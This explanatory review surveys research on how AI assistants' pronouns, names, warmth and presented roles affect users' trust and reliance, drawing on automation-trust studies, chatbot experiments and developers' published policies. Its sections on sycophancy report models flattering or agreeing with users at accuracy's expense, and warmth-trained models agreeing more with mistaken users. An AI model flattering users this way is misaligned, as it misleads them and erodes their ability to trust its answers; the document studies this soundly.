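# How relational framing and forms of address shape users' trust in AI

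## What trust, reliance and relational cues are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs that run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it. Their makers give them names and have them say "I" and thank people for their questions. In German or French, the assistants must also choose between a formal and a familiar word for "you". Some companies market them as friends or partners. A relational cue is any such wording or presentation that suggests a social relationship between user and AI. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers study whether these cues change how far people trust an AI and how often they follow it, and in particular whether the cues lead people to accept wrong answers.

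Suppose a user called Maria asks whether Toronto or Milan is further north. Milan is, by almost two degrees of latitude. An AI could give the wrong answer impersonally: "Toronto is further north." It could give it in the first person: "I can answer that one. Toronto is further north." Or it could add warmth and her name: "What a fun question, Maria! I'm so glad you asked. Toronto is further north."

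The error is the same each time, but Maria might respond differently. She might like the warm version more and rate it as more trustworthy on a questionnaire. She might skip the map she would otherwise have opened, or she might find the gushing suspicious and check more carefully. These responses need separate names because they do not reliably change together.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as adopting an AI's answer or choosing not to check it.

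Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, drawing on a general model of attitudes by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In that model, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent an operator who trusts a machine from using it. The operator may have no time to switch it on, or may judge that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. People also sometimes have to use a system they distrust.

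Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting its right ones. Lee and See describe cases of both with automation. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another case, paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Calibrated reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

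Recent evidence suggests that people's attitude towards an AI is only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who expressed more willingness to rely on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), users may like a personable AI more but be more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. In *REL-A.I*, an evaluation method for language models, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) chose to measure reliance because an experimenter can observe it, whereas trust is a state of mind.

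A higher trust rating is not necessarily a sign of a problem. A person who moves from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale may have started out too sceptical of a good system. Trusting people are not always careless, either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, against 18.7% for low scorers. This is one surprising result from an old laboratory task, but it is reason enough not to infer gullibility from a questionnaire alone.

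Trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See describe two ways to compare trust with capability. Calibration is whether the level of trust matches the level of capability, and resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. A user who correctly believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, but has no idea which answers are wrong, has perfect calibration and no resolution. Their advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

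### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One group sees the answers in a neutral style, and another sees the same answers in a warm style. The last column is for someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

| | Neutral style | Warm style | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 74 (92.5%) | 80 (100%) |
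| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) | 20 (100%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 40 pp | 22.5 pp | 0 pp |
| Right answers followed plus wrong answers rejected | 82 | 80 | 80 |

(A percentage point, pp, is the unit for a difference between two percentages.)

An experimenter who counted only how often people followed the AI would see a rise from 82 answers to 88 and might correctly report that warmth increases reliance. That count doesn't show whether the increase did any good. With the warm style, people accept two more right answers and four more wrong ones. The gap, which measures how much people's acceptance depends on whether the answer is correct, falls by almost half. They handle 80 answers correctly, as many as someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

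If the warm column instead showed people following 76 right answers and 11 wrong ones, the rates would be 95% for right answers and 55% for wrong ones. The gap would still be 40 points, but people would handle 85 answers correctly instead of 82. Reliance would rise, trust ratings would probably rise with it, and users would be better off.

The gap has a weakness as a measure. The rate for right answers cannot pass 100%, so a general rise in willingness to accept will squeeze the gap even if people judge the answers as well as before. Signal detection theory, a method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes, deals with this. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to advice from AI. Write H for the rate of following correct advice, F for the rate of following incorrect advice, and z for the function that converts a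 proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where a negative value means a general readiness to accept

For the invented numbers in the table, d′ falls from 1.28 with the neutral style to 0.92 with the warm one, and c moves from −0.64 to −0.98. With the warm style, people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and are worse at telling them apart. If only their readiness to accept had changed, accepting 92.5% of right answers would have meant accepting about 56% of wrong ones, or 11 of the 20. The other three accepted errors come from poorer discrimination.

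Accepting AI advice more readily can improve people's decisions. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with an AI that was correct, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. In a task on fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 87% and unaided people scored 51%, close to chance, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice. The AI in these datasets supplied labels or probabilities, not conversation, so the figures may not carry over to chatbots. They do show that a cue that makes people accept more advice, right or wrong, can be useful where they reject too much good advice.

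Overall scores can also hide the distinction in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). With explanations, they were somewhat more likely to follow advice whether it was correct or not, which raises a combined score whenever correct advice is more common than incorrect advice.

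Agreement can also mislead when the AI didn't cause it. If Maria already believed that Toronto lies further north, her agreement with the AI is no evidence that it influenced her. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), people answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then decided whether to revise their own. This procedure separates influence from prior agreement, and lets researchers count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one and how often they keep a right answer when the AI's is wrong.

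### Warmth, competence and computers as social actors

One explanation of why a friendly greeting would affect someone's judgement of geography starts with how people judge each other. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that people who meet a stranger have to determine whether the stranger means well or ill and whether the stranger can act on that intent. They call the judgement of intent warmth and the judgement of ability competence. The idea grew out of the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* to explain stereotypes of social groups. Many of these stereotypes are mixed, in that people pity groups they regard as warm but incompetent and envy groups they regard as competent but cold.

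That trade-off doesn't seem to hold for machines. If it did, a friendly AI would look less able, and its warmth might protect people from overreliance. But when Zhou and colleagues added greetings to an AI's answers, people rated the AI warmer and also slightly more competent.

The relative importance of warmth and competence may also differ for machines. Trust among humans depends more on warmth than on competence, according to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found the reverse for a chatbot. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people, most of them young, talked to every combination. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by about 2.3 points on a seven-point scale.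 The same step in warmth raised it by 0.6, nearly all of that between minimal and medium. Warmth also raised how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no detectable effect on that. The size of the competence effect must depend partly on how inept the minimal version was, and the study measured trust through ratings, not by counting the wrong answers people accepted. Still, warmth seems to affect anthropomorphism (the attribution of human characteristics to an AI) more than competence does, and trust less.

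Another tradition holds that people can respond socially to a machine without any belief about its intentions. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to machines automatically, even when they know they aren't dealing with a person. They argued that the brain evolved no separate response to machines that behave socially, because for almost all of human history only living creatures did. *Talking body* describes experiments by Nass and others in which people viewed a computer more positively when it was labelled a teammate, preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to machines.

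The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored students on American culture, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. There were ten students in each condition, and those who answered on the same computer rated it more favorably (5.6 against 4.5), much as people soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for it.

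Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference between the two conditions, which both scored 5.7. Heyselaar's explanation is that computers that behaved socially were new to people in the early 1990s and no longer are. Another possibility is that the original study, with ten students per condition, was too small to establish the effect. Heyselaar also concedes that modern participants may assume all computers share data, in which case they might have been polite on both machines.

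The failed replication is less conclusive for chatbots than it might appear. The 1994 computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and its designers had removed every hint of a self or of emotions, whereas modern assistants give many such hints. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes this argument, and adds that the older findings should apply to language models because the technology is still emerging. But if novelty drives the effect, it should fade as chatbots become ordinary. There is also evidence that the response isn't purely automatic. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did only when it was labelled "human", so people's beliefs about their partner evidently matter.

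### Four kinds of relational cue

There are four kinds of relational cue. The first is how the AI refers to itself, such as by saying "I" or "this system", using a human name, or claiming to be glad. The second is how it addresses the user, whether by first name, by title, or with a formal or familiar pronoun. The third is tone, which includes greetings, praise, sympathy and apology. The fourth is the AI's role, such as tool, tutor, friend or companion. A company can set that role in its marketing or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Users can also set it by talking to the AI as a friend.

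Existing schemes classify these cues differently. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts anthropomorphic cues into perceptual (such as faces), linguistic, behavioural and cognitive (such as displays of reasoning). That works for robots and avatars, but it puts pronouns, formality and emotional expression in a single linguistic group, and these are the cues one wants to separate for text assistants. Addressing a user as "Dr Rossi", for example, signals a rather distant relationship without necessarily making the AI seem more human.

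The warm answer about Toronto differs from the impersonal one in self-reference, address and tone. An experiment comparing only those two versions could show a large effect without showing whether to remove the name, the "I" or the exclamation mark.

### Sycophancy and two routes to harm

So far only the wording around the answer has changed, but in real use the answer may change too. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a model is sycophantic if Maria writes "It's Toronto, surely?" and it agrees because she seems to want agreement. Social sycophancy is the broader tendency to excessively affirm a user's actions, perspective or self-image, even when no factual claim is at issue.

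A relational cue can therefore do harm by making people check less or accept more, or by making the model wrong more often. Developers risk the second harm if they make a model friendlier by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). In the invented example, people accepted 10 wrong answers in 100 questions with the neutral style. If warmth affects only the people, they accept 70% of the 20 wrong answers, which is 14. If it affects only the model, lowering its right answers from 80 to 70, people accept half of the 30 wrong answers, which is 15. If it affects both, they accept 70% of 30, which is 21.

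Even that estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the extra errors occur at random. Sycophantic errors occur where the user is already mistaken, which is where she is least likely to notice them. Some of the better measures of reliance also miss them. As Raees and Papangelis's classification shows, methods that count only how people resolve a disagreement with the AI have no category for cases in which the person starts out wrong, the AI is wrong too, and the person stays wrong. These methods would therefore not count Maria's continued belief that Toronto lies further north.

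## Four views on human-like and friendly AI

Researchers and developers disagree about which of these two harms matters more, and about what to do. Critics of human-like design think a name, an "I" and a warm greeting lead users to trust answers they ought to check. Sceptics reply that such cues have little effect on average, and that their effects differ between countries. Researchers who study sycophancy care less about the wording than about whether the assistant tells users they are right. The companies that build assistants want to keep them warm without the flattery.

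The critics would delete the greeting, Maria's name and the "I'm so glad" from the gushing answer about Toronto. The sceptics would ask for evidence that these touches make people like Maria accept more errors. The sycophancy researchers would check whether the model picked Toronto because Maria did. The companies would like their models to keep the warm tone and Maria's name but give the correct answer, Milan.

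### Human-like cues invite unearned trust

When a colleague says "I'm fairly sure", the phrase is informative because the colleague remembers being right or wrong before and will be embarrassed to be wrong again. A language model can produce the same words because training made them likely, whether or not the answer is reliable. Critics argue that the words seem credible coming from a model because of how people use them with each other.

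In *Mirages* (2023), an influential paper on anthropomorphism in dialogue systems, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues argue that designers' choices lead people to personify these systems more than they otherwise would. They accept that people will personify anything that converses, at least a little. But they warn that someone who relates to a system as if it were human may over-rely on it where mistakes are dangerous. They also describe harms unrelated to accuracy, such as reinforcing gender stereotypes. They therefore ask developers to attend to the many small features of language that lead users to personify a system.

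Xiao and colleagues think this worry has become too dominant and want designers to make more use of human-like features, but they still call the concerns legitimate. They mention incidents in which users disclosed personal financial information to chatbots they perceived as trustworthy humans.

The critics can also argue that a small effect matters when many people use AI. As an invented example, suppose a billion users each meet one wrong answer a week, and a friendly style makes them one percentage point more likely to accept it. Users would then accept ten million more errors a week, but an experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss the effect. So a small study that finds no effect offers little reassurance.

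*HumT DumT* (2025), by Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky, introduced a measure of how human-like a text sounds and applied it to datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. In many contexts, people preferred the less human-like answer. The paper also presented a method for reducing a model's human-like tone without hurting its performance. If these results hold up widely, they weaken the objection that users like human-like AI and that removing the cues, as critics propose, would make the product worse.

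People give a different answer when asked directly. In a ten-country survey reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 76.2% said they would prefer a more human-like AI than the one they had just talked to. Both results could be right, since someone may like the idea of a more human AI and still pick the plainer of two answers to a question about tax.

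### The effects are too uneven for general rules

Schimmelpfennig did that research at Google Research, where the other three authors work, and has since moved to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Google sells a chatbot and so has an interest in the question, though the team tested one of OpenAI's models. They challenge an argument they find throughout the ethics literature, that human-like design makes people see the AI as human, which makes them trust it, and that this trust makes them vulnerable.

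Schimmelpfennig and colleagues accept the first link but dispute the second. In their experiments, more human-like design made the chatbot seem more human but did not raise trust overall. They suggest that people trust an AI when they think it can help them and shares their goals, and the human-like version did not change people's views on either point. On this account, human-likeness adds to trust only where people also see competence and a shared purpose.

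Their other argument concerns culture. The same design choices were associated with higher trust ratings in Brazil and, in one version, lower ratings in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about single countries from these exploratory comparisons. But if the direction of the effect can vary, a rule based on American evidence might protect nobody in Japan and deprive users elsewhere of something useful. They want rules that depend on the use, the system and the users, and they accept human-like features where little is at stake.

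When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 22.5% mentioned the speed of its responses, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Regulators might have other good reasons to stop chatbots from claiming to have feelings, but such a rule would not change most of what people noticed.

Xiao and colleagues go further and want designers to adjust how human-like a system is to match its competence. They represent the combined strength of its human-like cues by a single parameter, α. A very human-like system that performs poorly creates expectations it can't meet, and users may reject it. They also want designers to balance human-like language with clear signals that the system isn't human, and they don't recommend maximum human-likeness.

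This advice would suit a system with one level of competence, but a language model may explain French grammar very well and count the exceptions poorly, in the same conversation and with the same personality. No single setting of α matches both levels. A designer would need to vary the cues with the reliability of each answer, which requires the system to estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

The sceptics' evidence also has limits, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants chatted by text for a few minutes about everyday subjects such as food. People seeking medical advice or help in a crisis might respond differently, as might people who have talked to the same chatbot for months. The evidence counts heavily against the claim that human-like design always produces excessive trust, but we can infer much less from it about the situations that worry the critics most.

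### Agreement does the damage, whatever the tone

Suppose a man describes how he treated his sister and asks an AI whether he was wrong. If the AI tells him he did the right thing, he may not apologise, whether its tone is warm or formal.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Affirming replies left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, and these effects did not differ significantly between warm and machine-like styles. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style is unlikely to solve the problem. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them either.

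Social sycophancy is hard to catch by checking facts, because a model can contradict a user's words and still flatter the user. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". No reference can confirm or refute that reply in the way a map can settle a question about Toronto and Milan.

Removing human cues, as the critics propose, could backfire if it makes an AI seem more impartial, because people might then mistake its flattery for a fair judgment. Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. This is speculation, since the machine-like replies did no more harm than the warm ones, but it is a reason not to assume that an impersonal AI is safe.

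Cheng and colleagues also doubt that the market will curb flattery. People rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains models on users' immediate satisfaction will tend to reward flattery unintentionally, and will then lose users by removing it. They therefore suggest that regulators could require pre-release behavioural audits that measure how often a model endorses what users have done. They want developers to train for longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

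The comparison of styles used imagined conflicts and a single written reply, so it can't rule out that months of friendly conversation make flattery more persuasive. It also concerned only moral judgements about a person's own conduct, so it doesn't show whether a friendly tone makes people accept a wrong fact.

### Warmth has value and can coexist with candour

People already take personal matters to AI. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of with people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from one. Someone who has just described a miscarriage or a failed exam needs a tactful reply, and may well stop reading an impersonal one before reaching the useful part.

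Xiao and colleagues list research that reports benefits from human-like systems, including more realistic training environments in education, better adherence and empathy in virtual healthcare consultations, and a stronger bond between patient and therapist in psychiatry. These benefits go well beyond making a product pleasant. They still depend on what the AI says, though, because following advice more faithfully helps a patient only if the advice is right.

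Defenders of warmth argue that an AI can treat users warmly without accepting what they claim, just as a good teacher can be kind to a pupil while bluntly criticizing the pupil's essay. The main developers have adopted this position as policy.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' wellbeing and to avoid flattery and even white lies, a combination it calls being "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping the person find other sources of support. Claude should not encourage people to use it more than is good for them.

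Anthropic considers reliance on AI acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who doesn't want to learn programming, for example, can acceptably rely on Claude to write code. This differs from calibrated reliance, because a person could endorse leaving the code to Claude and still accept code that doesn't work.

OpenAI tries to separate warmth from agreement by making a model's tone easier to change than its truthfulness. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how this works in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Tone and style are weak defaults, which a model may adjust in response to hints, so if Maria writes in slang, it may answer in slang. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override, and which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A friendly conversation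 may therefore make the model friendlier, but it should not change the model's answer about how far north Toronto is. Maria could still ask the model to argue for Toronto, but she would know that the argument was one she had requested.

In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care. It dropped most of the detailed rules on style, which should now follow users' preferences more closely, according to the changelog as reported in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026). The model should still not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The text also now calls the model "GPT", a product name, instead of "the assistant", a role.

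Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's idea of care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. This has little to do with tone, and it sounds more like professionalism than friendship.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that OpenAI removed whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and objects that it treated them as matters of style. The objection has some force. If kindness is a value rather than a style, it is also a reason to tell someone an unwelcome truth, so users who turn it off might lose some candour as well as pleasantness.

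The new text does keep a version of that idea. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what a user "really" wants. In its example of an angry email, GPT can point out that the user might later regret sending it, and then leave the decision to the user.

The policies are evidence of what the companies are aiming for, but they do not show that the models behave as described. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and because a model can give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons.

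### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict comes from people talking about different harms. The critics worry about deception, emotional attachment and high-stakes mistakes, while the sceptics measured average trust after a few minutes of small talk, so both could be right. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues themselves say that some groups may be unusually susceptible to human-like cues, and call for more research on children, older adults and lonely people.

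Critics and defenders of warmth also tend to have different cues in mind. An assistant can show consideration by asking Maria how her exam went. If it also claims to have lain awake worrying about the exam, it misleads her about what it is. A developer could remove every such claim and keep the considerate questions. That would answer the complaint about deception, but it might not change the effect on trust.

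Sycophancy researchers and developers largely agree on the goal but disagree about who can be relied on to reach it. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will resist their own incentives, and want outside checks. An audit would be useful either way, since a company that is keeping its promise should pass.

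### What remains in dispute

The critics' argument about overreliance requires that human-like cues change what people do, and it is not yet clear that they change more than impressions. The ten-country research measured trust partly through behaviour, using the points that people entrusted to the AI in an economic game. But a person might entrust no extra points to a friendly chatbot and still rely on what it says about Toronto without checking the map.

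Developers need to be able to train a model to be warm without making it more agreeable. Anyone can write a friendly correction such as "It's Milan, though" by hand, but it is harder to train a model to do so reliably across millions of conversations. Researchers reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models they had trained to be warmer made more mistakes and agreed more with mistaken users. The sycophancy researchers' experiment varied the tone while keeping the verdict the same, so it shows how tone affects readers but not whether warmth training changes the verdict. If it does, a friendly tone that was harmless in the experiment would be harmful in the product. The critics would then have a good reason to cut warmth even if users found friendly answers no more convincing.

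Letting an assistant's style follow users' preferences is fairly safe if they notice flattery, because they can then discount it or switch it off. The people who called flattering models "objective" apparently didn't notice it, which suggests that many users don't. However, each of them saw only one kind of reply and had nothing to compare it with. People who use several assistants, or who see one assistant praise every business plan they show it, might notice the flattery, or they might believe the praise.

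The hardest question is whether any design reduces overreliance without causing underreliance. A colder style might make people reject good answers along with bad ones, and Berger and colleagues found that people already ignore a lot of correct advice. Similarly, training a model to disagree may teach it to contradict users who are right. The *Science* experiments can't settle this, because other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, and nobody had established who was right in the live conversations. A design that only changes how readily people accept answers, or how readily a model agrees with them, reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

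## Whether an AI's "I", name and stated role change trust

Researchers have tested the critics' argument by changing a pronoun, a description, a role or a name while keeping the AI's answers the same. Most then asked participants for their impressions of the system. A few asked whether participants believed particular answers, and not many recorded what participants did with them.

### "I" or "the system"

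*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of the pronoun "I". The team, most of whom worked at Google, recruited 2,165 US adults and had each of them put 20 prepared questions to a simulated language model. The questions covered medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, and included the dose of an antibiotic and whether milk is safe two days past its date. Everyone got the same answers, except that each answer began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. Half of each group also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers aloud.

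The voice had the clearer effect. People who heard it rated the system as more human-like, though by less than one point out of 25, and its answers as more accurate. They did not find the system more trustworthy overall and were no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

Replacing "the system" with "I" had much less effect. It didn't change ratings of human-likeness or overall trustworthiness, and it had no general effect on how accurate the answers seemed. It made answers seem more accurate and less risky to rely on in only one of the five topics, medication. For careers, it made them seem less accurate and riskier.

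Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" may have made the system sound like an expert on drugs but made its career advice sound like personal opinion. The pattern may instead come from the statistical analysis. The model measured how far the effect of "I" in each topic departed from its average across all five topics. These departures must sum to zero, so an above-average effect in one topic requires a below-average effect in at least one other. The participants also gave 43,300 accuracy ratings in total, so even quite small departures could be statistically significant.

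The risk question is also an odd measure of trust. It was about how risky it would be if the system had got the information wrong, and a wrong antibiotic dose is equally dangerous whether or not the answer began with "I".

The lack of a general effect is not conclusive either. The two versions differed only in a stock opening that people saw 20 times, and Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have started ignoring it. A modern assistant also uses "I" to apologise, describe its reasoning and hedge, and users can learn something about an answer from a hedge such as "I'm not sure". The experiment tested none of these uses. Cohn and colleagues still advise developers to consider alternatives to "I", but one topic out of five is weak evidence for that advice.

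People who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. But the human-likeness score included a rating of the system's competence, so the two ratings are correlated partly because both measure how good people thought the system was.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, used the same two manipulations to compare four generations in a sample of 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. Baby boomers were more likely to say they would check answers about medication and health, while the youngest group was more likely to say they would check answers about cooking. But the cues had similar effects in every generation. The voice again raised human-likeness and perceived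 accuracy, and "I" again had no overall effect. The design is so close to the earlier one that the study adds little about other ways an AI might use "I", but it does make it less likely that younger or older people reacted strongly in a way the earlier average didn't show.

### Reading about a chatbot and talking to one

People also form a view of an AI from what others write about it. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in Germany.

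In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version described the chatbot in human-like terms, as warm and empathetic. Another used machine-like terms, such as precision and objectivity, and a third used neither. Half the articles stressed progress and half stressed risks.

Machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral version. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The two margins of error overlap a good deal, so the experiment shows that machine-like wording can raise trust, but not that it clearly does so more than human-like wording. Silva Luna and colleagues attribute the gain from machine-like wording to the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are systematic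 and accurate. Readers of the machine-like version agreed with that idea more strongly, and those who agreed with it trusted the chatbot more.

However, those figures apply only to the articles about risk. In the articles about progress, the benefit of machine-like wording shrank by 0.48 points, which eliminated it, and human-like wording scored about 0.12 points below neutral. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the wording reassured readers the article had worried, and that the others didn't need reassurance.

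The machine-like version also described the chatbot as precise and objective, which gives readers a reason to trust it whatever they believe about machines in general. An American experiment supports this reading. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited articles to change only the human-like language and not the facts. Both versions said that nobody understands language models, for example, but one referred to how they "think" and the other to the mechanisms behind them. Among the 815 participants, one group read alarming articles about AI's dangers. Those articles shifted people's views, but the human-like language made little or no difference to them. The study asked about matters such as job losses and human control and did not measure trust in a chatbot, so the comparison with the German result is loose. Still, it suggests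 that readers respond more to what an article claims about an AI than to whether it uses human-like language.

In the second German experiment, 868 people chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a chip icon and a terse, factual style. This time the machine-like version had no advantage. Trust in Kai was 0.15 points lower, which is within the margin of error, and the two bots did not differ detectably in credibility or usefulness. But Kai scored 0.54 points higher on parasocial interaction, a one-sided feeling of having a relationship with a character or machine.

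Silva Luna and colleagues nevertheless credit Kai with "indirect" gains in trust. Kai gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone responsive, and people who had that sense trusted the bot more. The researchers estimate that this indirect effect added 0.26 points to trust. But something else about Kai cancelled the gain, so replacing InfoBot with Kai would have made users feel closer to the bot without making them trust it more.

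Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI by different standards when they read about it than when they talk to it. They may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The first was about medical advice and varied a journalist's description, while the second was about a new technology and varied the bot itself. The second experiment also had no neutral bot, so Kai and InfoBot could both have raised trust or both lowered it.

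Participants may not all have answered carefully. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, which would have removed about three quarters of the participants in each experiment. They relaxed this rule before analysing the data. Some blocks had only three or four questions, so identical answers do not always mean carelessness.

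Trust varied more with people's existing attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it than with any difference in wording. Each extra point on an index combining the three was associated with 0.76 points more trust in the first experiment and 0.48 points more in the second.

### Machine, tool or companion

A company can also tell people what role its AI plays. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes long, that differed in one section. The machine video explained how language models generate text, the tool video explained what tasks they suit, and the companion video presented them as potential social partners with intentions of their own. They based these versions on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people can explain a complex system by its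 physical workings, by its purpose, or by its beliefs and intentions.

In November 2024, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, from 4.47 to 5.00 on a seven-point scale. It raised ratings of emotional capacities, a group that included having intentions, from 1.62 to 2.15. Even its viewers mostly denied that language models have an emotional life. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own.

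People who had watched the companion video gave the lowest ratings of trust in the models' outputs (4.31), and people who had watched the tool video gave the highest (4.77). This fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's competence raises trust more than its warmth does, since a tool sounds useful, while a companion might be pleasant but bad at answering questions.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new people and tested reliance directly. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with the help of Theta, a fictitious AI. Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, which they can. Both versions of the right answer were yes, but the consistent one described divers exploring the ruins, while the inconsistent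 one went on to mention a complete ban on diving there.

The role made no detectable difference to how often people followed Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% after no video. Across all groups, people agreed with about 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues attribute it to mistaken beliefs that people already held. People relied on Theta too much, but presenting it as a companion didn't measurably add to this.

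The machine video's one effect was to make people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Every group was less willing to follow such answers, but those who had watched this video were the most wary. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. Being reminded how the machinery works may have led them to read more critically. The extra care couldn't help them much in this test, because half the self-contradictory answers were right. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is more likely to signal an error, so this wariness would probably be useful.

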